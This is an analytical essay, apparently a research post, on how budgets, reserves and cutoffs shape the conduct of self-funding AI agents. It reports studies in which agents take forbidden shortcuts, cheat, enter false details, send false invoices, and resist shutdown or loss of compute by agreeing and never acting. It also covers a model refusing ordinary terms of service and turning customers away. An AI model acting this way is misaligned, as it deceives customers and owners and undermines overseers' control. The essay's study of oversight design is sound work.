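*EconEvals* (2025) used shorter delays. It had 16 models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. If a model is present-biased, its rate should be highest for the shortest delay. Here are the rates for five of the models.

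| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month, but even the largest difference was only about $1 on $100. Gemini 3 Pro Preview treated $100 now as equal to about $102.10 in a month, compared with about $101 at its six-month rate. That difference corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.99, and the agent in the example skips its check only if $\beta$ is below 0.77.

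Even that small difference may not be bias. In one reply, Gemini chose $100 now over $105 in a month, partly on the grounds that $5 was too little to make up for waiting and keeping track of the payment. A fixed inconvenience worth $1 adds about 12 percentage points to the annual rate over one month but only 1 point over a year, which is close to Gemini's pattern.

Other studies fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. This shape can also cause changes of mind. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that it closely matched GPT-4o's choices, and that it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared how steep the curve is for models and people. If a reward of $A$ dollars arrives after $t$ days, its present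 value is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kt}$$

The estimated discount rate, $k$, was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models tested. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a typical person and at least $87 to a model. But the models' patience wasn't stable. One small model became more present-biased when it wrote out its reasoning, while another, twice its size, became more patient.

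It is also unclear how well such answers predict what a model does as an agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how much models cared about their own payoff, other players, inequality and the environment, using both standard questionnaires and the models' behaviour in three games. The questionnaire results did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. The study didn't cover patience, but a model that chooses to wait for hypothetical money might still skip a check in the middle of a job.

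A better test would offer an agent the same check twice, once a week ahead and once on the day, to see whether its choice changes. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls such changes of mind the defining feature of present bias. It also warns that researchers can estimate the product of $\beta$ and $\delta$ precisely from people's choices but are likely to estimate each one separately much less precisely. The tester would have to keep the agent's circumstances the same both times, because in the model from *Why wait?* (2026), someone who always chooses optimally can still reverse a preference if rewards and discount rates change differently over time.

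### Forgetting, poor forecasts and deadlines

In April 2026 the AI safety startup Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within a month and brought in $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending went on setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

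Judging only by its accounts, Mona seems to buy whatever it wants now and ignore next month's bills. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona reordered items because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. An agent that doesn't know it has gloves may sensibly order more. Forgetting doesn't explain why Mona also bought canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. Giving the agent a list of past orders before each purchase would test Petersson's explanation. The reordering should stop if the agent had forgotten its earlier orders, but not if it was knowingly putting the present first.

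An agent may also overspend early because it underestimates what the rest of the job will cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could estimate what they still needed to spend. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each agent doing a task with no budget enforced. They then replayed the record one step at a time and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say that it could not finish within the budget.

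On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Even in the best case, on successful runs, the true cost fell within the predicted range only half the time. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that were better at a task were not reliably better at predicting its cost.

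Suppose an agent has $20 and expects to need $8 to finish a job. It buys a $10 tool, and the job turns out to need $15. With only $10 left, the agent has to skip its final checks or leave the job unfinished. It took the later costs into account but underestimated them, so a higher $\beta$ would not have helped.

Deadlines also cause agents to neglect later costs and rewards. An agent told to make as much money as it can in 72 hours has no reason to spend $10 to prevent a loss next week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose it 95 to 100% of the time, while the small model that the researchers studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time. Capable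 models thus tend to ignore rewards that would arrive after the deadline. If an owner judges an agent only on this month's profit, the agent may be following its instructions correctly when it neglects next month's refunds.

An agent may also fail to look ahead. The model of choice used by Abels and colleagues has one parameter for how heavily an agent discounts later consequences and another for how often it considers only the next step. Estimating both from an agent's choices could show whether it gave the later cost too little weight or never considered it.

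### Matching the remedy to the cause

An owner can look for signs of each cause before changing the budget.

| Cause | Likely sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The agent plans a check and drops it on the day, though nothing else has changed | Locked checking fund, or money paid in instalments |
| Shortage of cash | It skips checks only before payments arrive | Smoothed income |
| Forgetting | It repeats purchases, but stops when it sees past orders | A record of purchases that it reads before buying |
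| Poor forecasts | Jobs keep costing more than it expected | Running forecasts and early warnings |
| A short horizon | It ignores only costs that fall after its deadline | A score that includes later refunds and complaints |

Instalments limit how much a present-biased agent can spend early. Suppose the agent with a $\beta$ of 0.7 receives $300 for four weeks' work, and each doubling of a week's spending is equally valuable to it. Spending $75 a week would be best. But each week the agent gives that week a weight of 1 and every later week a weight of 0.7, so in the first week it spends

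$$\frac{300}{1 + 3 \times 0.7} \approx \$97$$

The agent makes the same kind of decision each week, spending about $85, $70 and finally $49. If the owner pays $75 a week instead, the agent can't spend the last week's money in the first, but it also can't pay an unexpected $100 bill that week, which it could have done with the full $300. Instalments should therefore cover only planned spending, and the agent should have a separate reserve for emergencies.

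If the agent can pay for its $10 check in two instalments, $5 today and $5 next week, the cost weighs $5 + 0.7 × $5 = $8.50. This is less than the $9.10 weight of the loss, so the agent does the check. But deferring payment can also lead the agent to make bad purchases. If something costs $10 and brings in $8 today, the agent will buy it when payment isn't due until next week, because the cost then weighs only $7. Deferred payment is therefore safer for checks and maintenance than for purchases with an immediate benefit.

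Smoothing income helps an agent whose payments arrive unevenly. If it earns $70 in some months and nothing in others, it can put its earnings into an account that pays out $30 a month for its running costs. This works only if the account holds enough to cover consecutive months without income. Smoothing doesn't help an agent like Mona, which would order the same gloves even with a steady income.

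An ordinary program can make the running forecast for the agent without using any tokens. In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple projection that future turns would cost as much as past ones. If an agent has spent $12 in the first four of 12 turns, for example, the projection is another $24. The models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would need, but for money the simple projection was often about as good.

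A model's warning that a task is impossible can save money even when it comes late. Lin and colleagues calculated that if a program had stopped each run as soon as the model called it impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A self-funding agent would keep the money it would have spent on those tokens, though it might have to refund a customer. Letting the agent declare a job impossible also gives it an honest alternative to faking the result, but they did not test whether this option reduces cheating.

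### Showing the agent its balance

An agent can plan its spending better if it knows how much it has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a short message called the Budget Tracker, which tells a web-research agent after each step how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. On a set of hard research questions, the message raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% with a limit of 100 uses of each tool. Without the message, agents often stopped early with most of their allowance unused.

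The next table shows the results for the same model with a smaller limit.

| Limit for each tool | Budget Tracker | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of ten, the agent did about as well as an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, for 31% less money. But when both agents had a limit of ten, the one with the tracker spent more. The message also told it to make the best use of the available resources. That is good advice for an agent with a fixed allowance for one question, but a self-funding agent might take it as a reason to spend its reserve.

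Telling weaker models their budget may not be enough to keep them within it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found that two small models struggled to finish tasks within budget even though they saw the total and remaining amounts at every turn. Training with penalties for overspending substantially improved their results, including at budget levels they had not seen in training.

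A visible countdown might also put an agent under pressure, as a shrinking token budget seemed to do in the session at Anthropic where a model's "desperate" vector became active. The countdown could therefore help an agent plan its work but also make it more likely to cheat. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing only whether an agent sees a countdown and counting its lies and skipped checks. The studies of budget displays measured accuracy, cost and whether agents stayed within budget, and their agents faced no consequence for running out beyond failing the task.

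Until someone runs that test, an owner could keep the countdown in a separate program and show the agent only what it may spend on the current job. The program would forecast the balance and alert the owner when the money was close to running out. An agent with $100 and a $15 limit for the job could plan its work without being reminded at every step how long it has left. It would still need to know about larger commitments, such as next month's server bill, before accepting work it might not be able to finish.

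## What slack does to effort and to which agents survive

A reserve can reduce corner-cutting and still not be worth its cost if agents with spare money work less or waste it. Build or die's operator raised this objection but gave no figures. Economists have studied the same problem in firms since the 1970s, and their work suggests that the timing of the extra money matters as much as the amount.

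### Rescues that are hard to refuse

The economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" in 1976 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. Their managers had little reason to care about profit because they expected the state to cover losses. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, objected to limiting the concept to such rescues. The concept also fits an AI agent whose owner always tops up its wallet.

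Owners may keep paying because it is in their financial interest. Suppose an owner gives an agent $100 to build a data service. The agent spends it all and leaves the service half finished and worth nothing. Another $100 would finish the service, which would then sell for $130. If the owner refuses, the loss is $100. If the owner pays, the loss is only $70. The owner would not have started the project knowing this, but paying is now the better choice. The same situation arises whenever the finished project is worth more than the second payment but less than both payments together.

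Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, modeled this problem. A lender can't tell quick projects from slow, unprofitable ones until it has made the first loan, and by then a threat to refuse a second loan isn't believable. People with bad projects know this, so they apply.

Splitting the money between two lenders can make the threat believable again. The first lender has only $100, so a second must provide the $100 needed to finish the project, and will want $100 back on average. The first lender then keeps less of the value its supervision adds, so it supervises less. If the finished service is worth only $90 as a result, nobody will pay $100 to finish it, and people with bad projects stop applying. An owner of AI agents wouldn't get this benefit just by asking a colleague to approve top-ups. If the service would still sell for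 $130, the colleague could put in $100, recover it from the sale and leave the owner $30 better off than if they had abandoned the service.

But Dewatripont and Maskin also found that lenders who can't be drawn into rescues turn away good projects that are slow to pay off, so borrowers choose quick ones with smaller profits. An owner who never adds money will likewise favour agents whose businesses pay within weeks.

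The threat of being cut off halfway also deters only borrowers who would rather not start than have that happen. It may not deter an AI agent, which usually starts because its owner tells it to, and an agent that faces shutdown anyway loses nothing by trying.

### Reserves and top-ups

A fixed reserve that an agent receives in advance doesn't create a soft budget constraint, because, unlike a top-up, it doesn't reward the agent for running its balance down. Suppose one agent gets $400 at the start of the year, and another gets $200, plus a further $200 if its balance reaches zero. Both can spend up to $400. If the first agent wastes $50, it has $50 less for the rest of the year. If the second wastes $50, it gets its top-up sooner, and if it never runs out, it doesn't get the second $200.

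Paying the agent on a fixed date, whatever its balance, avoids this problem. So does giving it extra money after an event it can't cause, such as a price rise by its model provider.

A large reserve also makes it easier to justify refusing more money to an agent that runs out. Suppose half of an owner's agents are sound and gain $2 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $20, while the other half lose $2 a day and will certainly run out. With a reserve of $100, 37% of the sound agents also run out, so about 27% of the agents that run out are sound. With the $460 reserve, only 1% of the sound agents run out, so an agent that does is almost certainly one of the losing ones. The owner can then refuse to pay more without much risk of closing a sound agent.

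A stated rule against rescues means little if the owner breaks it. When Kaixin Tang of iLands restarted agents after a journalist asked about them, any agent that learned of it had reason to expect a rescue too. But nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents spend more freely when they expect one. An agent may learn to expect rescues only if it has a record of earlier top-ups, such as its own notes.

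### Spare cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers waste money they don't need even when nobody promises to rescue them. He meant the cash left over after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like the firm to pay this cash out, but managers tend to spend it because running a bigger firm brings them power and pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where companies that had grown rich on the high prices of the 1970s kept exploring for oil when returns were poor, and bought retailing and office equipment businesses.

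Jensen's remedy was debt, because a firm that owes interest has to pay out its spare cash. Debt works poorly for a self-funding agent, because interest also uses up the surplus that keeps the agent running. Its owner could instead withdraw only the money it holds above its reserve.

A reserve has a purpose, so it isn't quite spare cash in Jensen's sense, but the agent can see the money and may find other uses for it. Sakib and colleagues describe agents in MemeEconomy that responded to comfort in opposite ways. One with a strong lead chose an inoffensive meme about the ship stuck in the Suez Canal, reasoning that it didn't need a desperate shock. Another had already passed its target and decided that this allowed it to take "bigger risks".

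*Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), by Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, found that innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack and lower in those with very little or a lot. They surveyed departments in the subsidiaries of two multinational companies and measured slack by asking how badly a department's output would suffer over the next year if it lost a tenth of its staff time or a tenth of its budget. They argued that slack gives people room to experiment but also weakens the discipline to drop experiments that aren't working.

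Later studies of firms have mostly looked at financial performance. In *Organizational slack and firm performance during economic transitions* (2003), Justin Tan and Mike Peng found that Chinese companies tended to perform better with slack that was still free to use, and worse with slack absorbed into their costs. *Slack resources and firm performance* (2004), a meta-analysis by Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, found that firms with more slack performed better on average. This is consistent with Nohria and Gulati, because most firms may have less slack than the amount at which it starts to do harm. But successful firms also accumulate cash, so slack may be a result of good performance as well as a cause.

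None of these studies shows how many dollars an owner should give an agent. Tan and Peng's distinction is the easiest to apply. Money in an agent's wallet can still go to anything, but if the agent spends it on subscriptions and extra helpers, it will have monthly bills to pay. An owner could let an agent use its reserve to survive a bad month but forbid it to take on new regular costs because it has that reserve.

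### How much reserve is worth paying for

An owner should add to the reserve until the last dollar prevents no more harm than it costs. Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent with no reserve does $100 of avoidable harm a month, meaning harm that a large enough reserve would prevent. With a reserve of $R$ dollars, this falls to $100e^{-0.005R}$. Each dollar of reserve costs 10 cents a month, counting both the use of the money and any effort the agent stops making because it feels safe. The total monthly cost is

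$$C(R) = 100e^{-0.005R} + 0.10R$$

One more dollar of reserve prevents $0.5e^{-0.005R}$ dollars of harm a month, so the best reserve satisfies

$$0.5e^{-0.005R} = 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{\ln 5}{0.005} \approx 322$$

| Reserve | Avoidable harm left | Cost of the reserve | Total per month | Harm prevented by one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 50 cents |
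| $100 | $61 | $10 | $71 | 30 cents |
| $322 | $20 | $32 | $52 | 10 cents |
| $460 | $10 | $46 | $56 | 5 cents |
| $1,000 | $1 | $100 | $101 | 0.3 cents |

The best reserve leaves $20 of avoidable harm a month, because preventing more would cost more than the harm it prevented. A $1,000 reserve prevents nearly all of the avoidable harm but is slightly worse overall than no reserve. The exact size matters little near the best point, since holding $460 costs only about $4 a month more than holding $322.

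If the agent also does $400 of harm a month that no reserve prevents, perhaps because it sends false invoices at any balance, every total in the table rises by $400 and the best reserve stays at $322. An owner who mistook the whole $500 for avoidable harm would hold about $644, twice as much, and pay $16 a month more than necessary. The owner therefore needs to know how much the harm falls as the reserve grows, which can't be worked out from total harm alone.

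The owner's best reserve also depends on how much of the harm the owner counts. If strangers bear most of the harm and the owner counts only $30 of the $100, the best reserve is about $81. If the owner counts $20 or less, the best reserve is zero.

The rule depends on each dollar helping less than the one before, which may not be true near a cutoff. In the earlier example of the $50 server bill, the agent with $20 needed another $20 before honest work could save it. An owner who added only $10 would have seen no benefit and might have stopped there.

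A monthly cost of 10 cents per reserve dollar is also very high for the use of money alone, since it amounts to 120% a year. If money costs 1% a month and the agent works equally hard with or without a reserve, each reserve dollar costs a cent a month and the best reserve rises to about $782. Most of the case for a small reserve in this example therefore depends on whether agents work less hard when they have one.

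### Whether AI agents slacken

Managers with slack may work less hard because effort is tiring, or overspend because a bigger firm brings them status. A language model gets neither rest nor status. It might still do less when it has ample reserves, either because it imitates people or because its instructions no longer seem to require more.

A December 2026 benchmark, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), looks at first like evidence of this. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 businesses lost money. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, payment tools and web hosting. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to give easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

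| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was correct in hindsight, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15.

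MMM-Bench can't show whether starting with $1,000 made Astra passive. Every business started with the same sum, so there was no poorer group for comparison. None came close to running out, since the biggest loss was $503. The published results left out the cost of computing, so thinking hard didn't reduce an agent's reported profit. Profit over 77 hours was the only score, so an agent that expected to lose money on advertising should have avoided it whether it had $100 or $1,000.

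The size of the balance also doesn't explain the differences in honesty. Neon and Fable started with the same amount of money, but Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date.

Other results suggest agents can be idle without being rich. The agents that slept through most of Bottleneck Labs' business trial had only $300 each, and in the simulation by Hansen and colleagues, several agents spent less energy when work was scarce. Astra's caution also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running vending machines, the earlier GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, the highest balance on the leaderboard. It may have worked harder because the business could make money.

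In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), removing the threat of a cutoff changed how some simulated agents behaved. Groups of four agents drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods, taking up to 36 units each time. In one version, an agent's take had no lasting consequences. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units. The program added the agent's take to its reserve, deducted 20 units for running costs each period, and permanently removed the agent if its reserve reached zero.

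After the game, the surviving agents said how much they would take if others took little. Agents running Llama 4 Maverick answered 30 units or more when nothing was at stake, but about 18 when they had a reserve to maintain. Amazon's Nova Pro showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers either way, but its agents played differently. In the last period, they took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average when nothing was at stake, and 6.0 more under the threat of removal.

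So a cutoff can restrain agents as well as tempt them. It may have restrained them here by giving them a number to aim for, which the agents in DECIDE-SIM that kept tapping the grid seem to have lacked. If so, an owner could soften the cutoff and still provide the number by telling the agent how much it needs. The simulation can't confirm this, because the version with removal also added a running balance and the arithmetic of costs, and any of these could have caused the difference.

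### Which agents a cutoff leaves

A hard cutoff also affects conduct by changing which agents remain. If careful agents earn less, more of them will run out of money, and the agents left will be less careful on average even if no agent changes its behavior.

That happened in the simulation by Downes and colleagues. An agent's costs over eight periods were 160 units, of which its reserve covered 50, so to survive it had to take an average of at least

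$$\frac{8 \times 20 - 50}{8} = 13.75$$

Many agents took less than this. Of the 60 agents running on each model, the program removed 13 for Claude, 15 for Llama and 19 for Nova. The removed agents took an average of 11.7 to 13.4 units, depending on the model, compared with 16.0 to 17.7 for the survivors. Only survivors could answer the questions after the game, so the answers leave out the most restrained agents.

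The program granted every request in full, and the stock could never collapse. The agents seem to have held back because they had read a story about a shared stock that could recover if people did so. Their restraint helped nobody, and they could have taken more without harming anyone. Any agent that averaged less than 13.75 had to run out, so the removals follow from the arithmetic. The simulation shows clearly how a cutoff can remove restrained agents, but not how often this happens in real markets.

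A larger reserve would have protected them. With 100 units at the start instead of 50, an agent would have needed an average of only 7.5 units a period. An agent with the removed agents' average take could have survived easily, provided it didn't respond to the larger reserve by taking much less.

MemeEconomy's tournament suggests the opposite. All ten models competed at once, and none was eliminated. The three that chose harmful memes least often (21.7% to 23.3% of the time) took the top three places. The two that chose them most often (87.5% and 91.7% of the time) finished last. A cutoff that then removed the bottom two would have lowered the group's average rate of harmful choices from 46% to 35%.

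But harmful memes were a poor choice in this game only because moderators removed them often enough. At the actual removal rate of 30%, the best harmful meme had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one in all 98 events. At 10%, its expected payoff would have been at least as high in 28 of them. Where cheating goes unnoticed more often, the same cutoff could favour agents that cheat. We can't tell from Bottleneck Labs' trial whether false invoices would have been profitable, because the company voided them immediately.

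A reserve weakens selection in both directions. In a hypothetical group, half the agents are honest and half cheat. Honest agents gain $2 a day on average, and every agent's daily income has a standard deviation of $20. The ruin formula gives the share of cheats among the agents that never run out of money.

| Cheats' average daily gain | Reserve of $100 | Reserve of $460 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 58% | 50% |
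| $1 | 38% | 48% |

When cheating is profitable, a reserve keeps honest agents running that would otherwise have failed, but when cheating is unprofitable, it does the same for cheats that a hard cutoff would have removed. An owner who can reliably catch cheating therefore loses something by softening the cutoff, though that owner could simply shut down the agents caught cheating.

Copying successful agents makes selection much stronger. Suppose cheats gain $4 a day and every agent starts with $100. After each round, the owner replaces each failed agent with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor and resets every agent's balance to $100. Over five rounds, the share of cheats rises from 50% to about 83%, even if no agent becomes desperate or learns to cheat.

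A cutoff can also select for idleness. If Andon Labs had closed every MMM-Bench business that lost more than $150, it would have closed seven of the 15, and those seven had made seven of the 12 sales. Six of the eight remaining businesses had sold nothing.

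## A full budget design and an experiment to test it

Some self-funding agents already change how they work as their money runs down. One of the best documented is Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, a rented computer and the job of earning enough to keep running. On every turn, the agent sees its balance and which of four tiers it is in.

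| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses minimal inference and seeks "any path to revenue" |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Every agent also has three laws that it can't edit. The first forbids harm, deception and theft, and overrides survival. Another forbids spam and scams, and requires the agent to "accept death rather than violate Law One". A nearly bankrupt agent is therefore supposed to look everywhere for money but refuse any that it can't earn honestly. COAI, an alignment research group, argues that the critical tier is where an agent's behaviour may diverge from its stated values. This claim is not a test result, but other experiments give it some support.

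### Why the lowest tiers are risky

Automaton saves money by cutting the agent's inference to a minimum, which is reasonable if the alternative is to stop. But an agent on minimal inference can afford very little honest work and a good deal of dishonest work. A careful code audit takes many calls to the model, and so does checking it, while writing an invoice for an audit that never happened takes only one.

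Closing off honest work does seem to make agents break rules more often. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Adding a threat to the agent's existence lowered the rate by only half a percentage point. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget was short, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. When the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

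Switching to a cheaper model adds another risk, because the owner may have tested only the expensive one. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown. Claude Haiku 5.5 tried to prevent or delay the outcome in 61% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same developer, had one of the lowest rates. Haiku mostly stalled or handed the decision back, which is relatively mild misconduct, and cheaper models aren't always worse. But an owner who has checked one model's honesty knows little about its replacement, which in Automaton's design takes over when pressure is rising.

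### Six rules for one agent

Suppose an agent sells code audits for $20 each, about six a week, with a 14-day refund period. It costs $15 a day to run, including inference, failed attempts and transaction fees. It gains $2 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $20. Its weekly costs are $21 for servers, $28 for finding customers, $35 for doing audits and $21 for checking them.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost | How an agent might exploit it |
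|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reserve of $460 | Ordinary bad luck leaves only a gamble | Money tied up | Spend it on new projects |
| Closure fund of $120 | Customers lose money when the agent stops | More money tied up | Take orders it can't finish |
| Checks cut last | Bad work goes out when cash is short | Sales suffer sooner | Label other spending as checks |
| Pause at zero, with state saved | Deletion leaves the agent nothing to lose | Storage and review | Overspend and wait to come back |
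| $60 on the first of each month | Emergency top-ups reward running out | Money for agents that don't need it | Live on the allowance |
| Return of anything above $600 | Spare cash goes on waste | Less reason to earn more | Hide money or spend it early |

The $460 reserve comes from the ruin formula, with the risk of ruin set at 1%. The agent needs the owner's approval for any new monthly cost.

The closure fund is separate because the agent will have spent its operating reserve by the time it stops. Running Unattended describes a 60-day experiment in which a business sells a $39 playbook with a 14-day refund. A copy sold on day 60 remains refundable until day 74, but any refund after the experiment ends depends on what money the business has left or its human owner adds. The code-audit agent may have two paid audits unfinished at any time, so it needs $40 to refund them. It will also have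 delivered about 12 audits in the past two weeks. If a third of those customers wanted refunds, the agent would need another $80, which brings the fund to $120.

The agent can't spend this fund, which pays out only at closure or a pause. A limit of two unfinished orders keeps the agent from promising more than the fund can repay. Refunds should go only to the account that made the payment, since an agent could otherwise send "refunds" to its own wallet.

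When the balance falls below $300, the agent stops advertising and starting new projects. After that it wakes less often, which can save a lot of money. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents that had to pay for their own continued operation, and for a time woke them every five minutes. One agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. If waking less often isn't enough, the code-audit agent accepts fewer orders, and only those it can already afford to both audit and check, so it sells less as it gets poorer but still checks what it sells. A locked fund for checks would help here, as long as it pays only for named testing tools and someone occasionally looks at what they tested.

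### Whether a pause changes conduct

When the agent's balance reaches zero, a program saves its files and memory and stops it. The agent resumes once scheduled payments have brought its balance to $120, which takes two months. That wait is long enough that the agent still has a reason to avoid running out.

The evidence for pausing is mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran scenarios in which they varied one condition at a time. Agents blocked the outcome the person needed in 24% of runs when that outcome meant the agent's permanent deletion, but in only 12% when it meant a restricted mode that kept the agent's settings and data. Of the eight conditions they varied, this one made the most difference. The rate fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

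Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found no such benefit when they gave agents programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The three models that cheated in their main experiment had a cheating rate of 68% without pressure and 67% under a threat of shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' result is consistent with this, although an elimination rule increased harmful choices in MemeEconomy.

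Zhang and colleagues looked at whether agents obstruct decisions about themselves, while the other two studies mainly looked at whether agents cheat to finish a job. Pausing may therefore make an agent easier to stop without making it bill any more honestly. That would still be useful, but it isn't the benefit claimed for slack.

A separate program should make the budget cuts and carry out the pause, and it should record any attempt to cancel them. When agents in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios had to carry out the unwelcome step themselves, 82% of those that resisted prevented it, usually by agreeing and then never doing it. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, fewer than half of the resisting agents prevented it. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when someone asked them to give up access or computing power, which is what a budget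 cut amounts to.

That program has to control the agent's wallet and model access as well as its server. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent able to rent new machines can treat each one as disposable. An Automaton agent can also edit its own code and wake schedule, and Conway Research names only the constitution and core laws as protected from its edits.

### Scheduled payments and the cap

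Masumori and colleagues tried scheduled payments in practice. Their agents began with a fixed balance of $600 that they had to replenish or use up, and none earned enough to keep going. On May 9 the researchers switched to an allowance of $15 a day. The agents then posted fewer messages, but the share they wrote unprompted stayed high. The first income any of them earned without being assigned a task was $5, from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays in June.

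The allowance kept the agents running, but we can't tell from it how scheduled payments affect honesty, because there was no comparison group and the researchers changed much else along the way. For example, shortly before the switch they removed an instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation. They report no harmful escalation or resource grabs, but people were watching the agents and could stop any of them.

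The code-audit agent would get far less, $60 a month against running costs of about $450, so the allowance wouldn't cover its costs. The payment mainly protects against errors in the owner's estimates. If the agent turns out to only break even, $60 a month restores the $2 daily gain that the $460 reserve depends on. But the owner may end up supporting a business with no future, so the payments need an end date or a yearly review.

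The cap is higher than the reserve because withdrawals shorten an agent's life. If we ignore the monthly payments and assume the agent's business never changes, it would last about 13 years on average with a $460 cap and about 54 years with a $600 cap. An agent near the cap has little reason to earn more, so the owner could let it put half of any surplus toward approved projects. Automaton agents can also create "children" and fund their wallets. This would be an easy way around a cap, so the cap should cover all the wallets that an agent and its children control.

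### One bad month

Suppose sales over four weeks fall from the usual $476 or so to $280. About one four-week period in 30 would be this bad or worse. The table compares an agent with Automaton's tiers and $100 to one with the new rules and the full reserve. Conway Research's description of the tiers gives no dollar thresholds, so assume that low compute begins below $75 and costs $70 a week, and the critical tier begins below $30 and costs $35 a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, both agents change their spending only at the end of a week, and the table leaves out the monthly payment.

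| Week | Sales | Tiers, starting with $100 | New rules, starting with $460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $55, low compute | $415 |
| 2 | $20 | $5, critical | $330 |
| 3 | $60 | Dead after one day | $285, stops advertising |
| 4 | $140 | | $348 |

The first agent spends the second week doing audits on a cheaper model. It then has $5 and one day left to raise more money. Its next honest sale would not have come until day 18, so only a false invoice is likely to bring in money in time. When the agent stops operating, any customer waiting for an audit has nobody to ask for a refund. The second agent checks every audit, cuts only its advertising and ends the month with $112 less than it started with.

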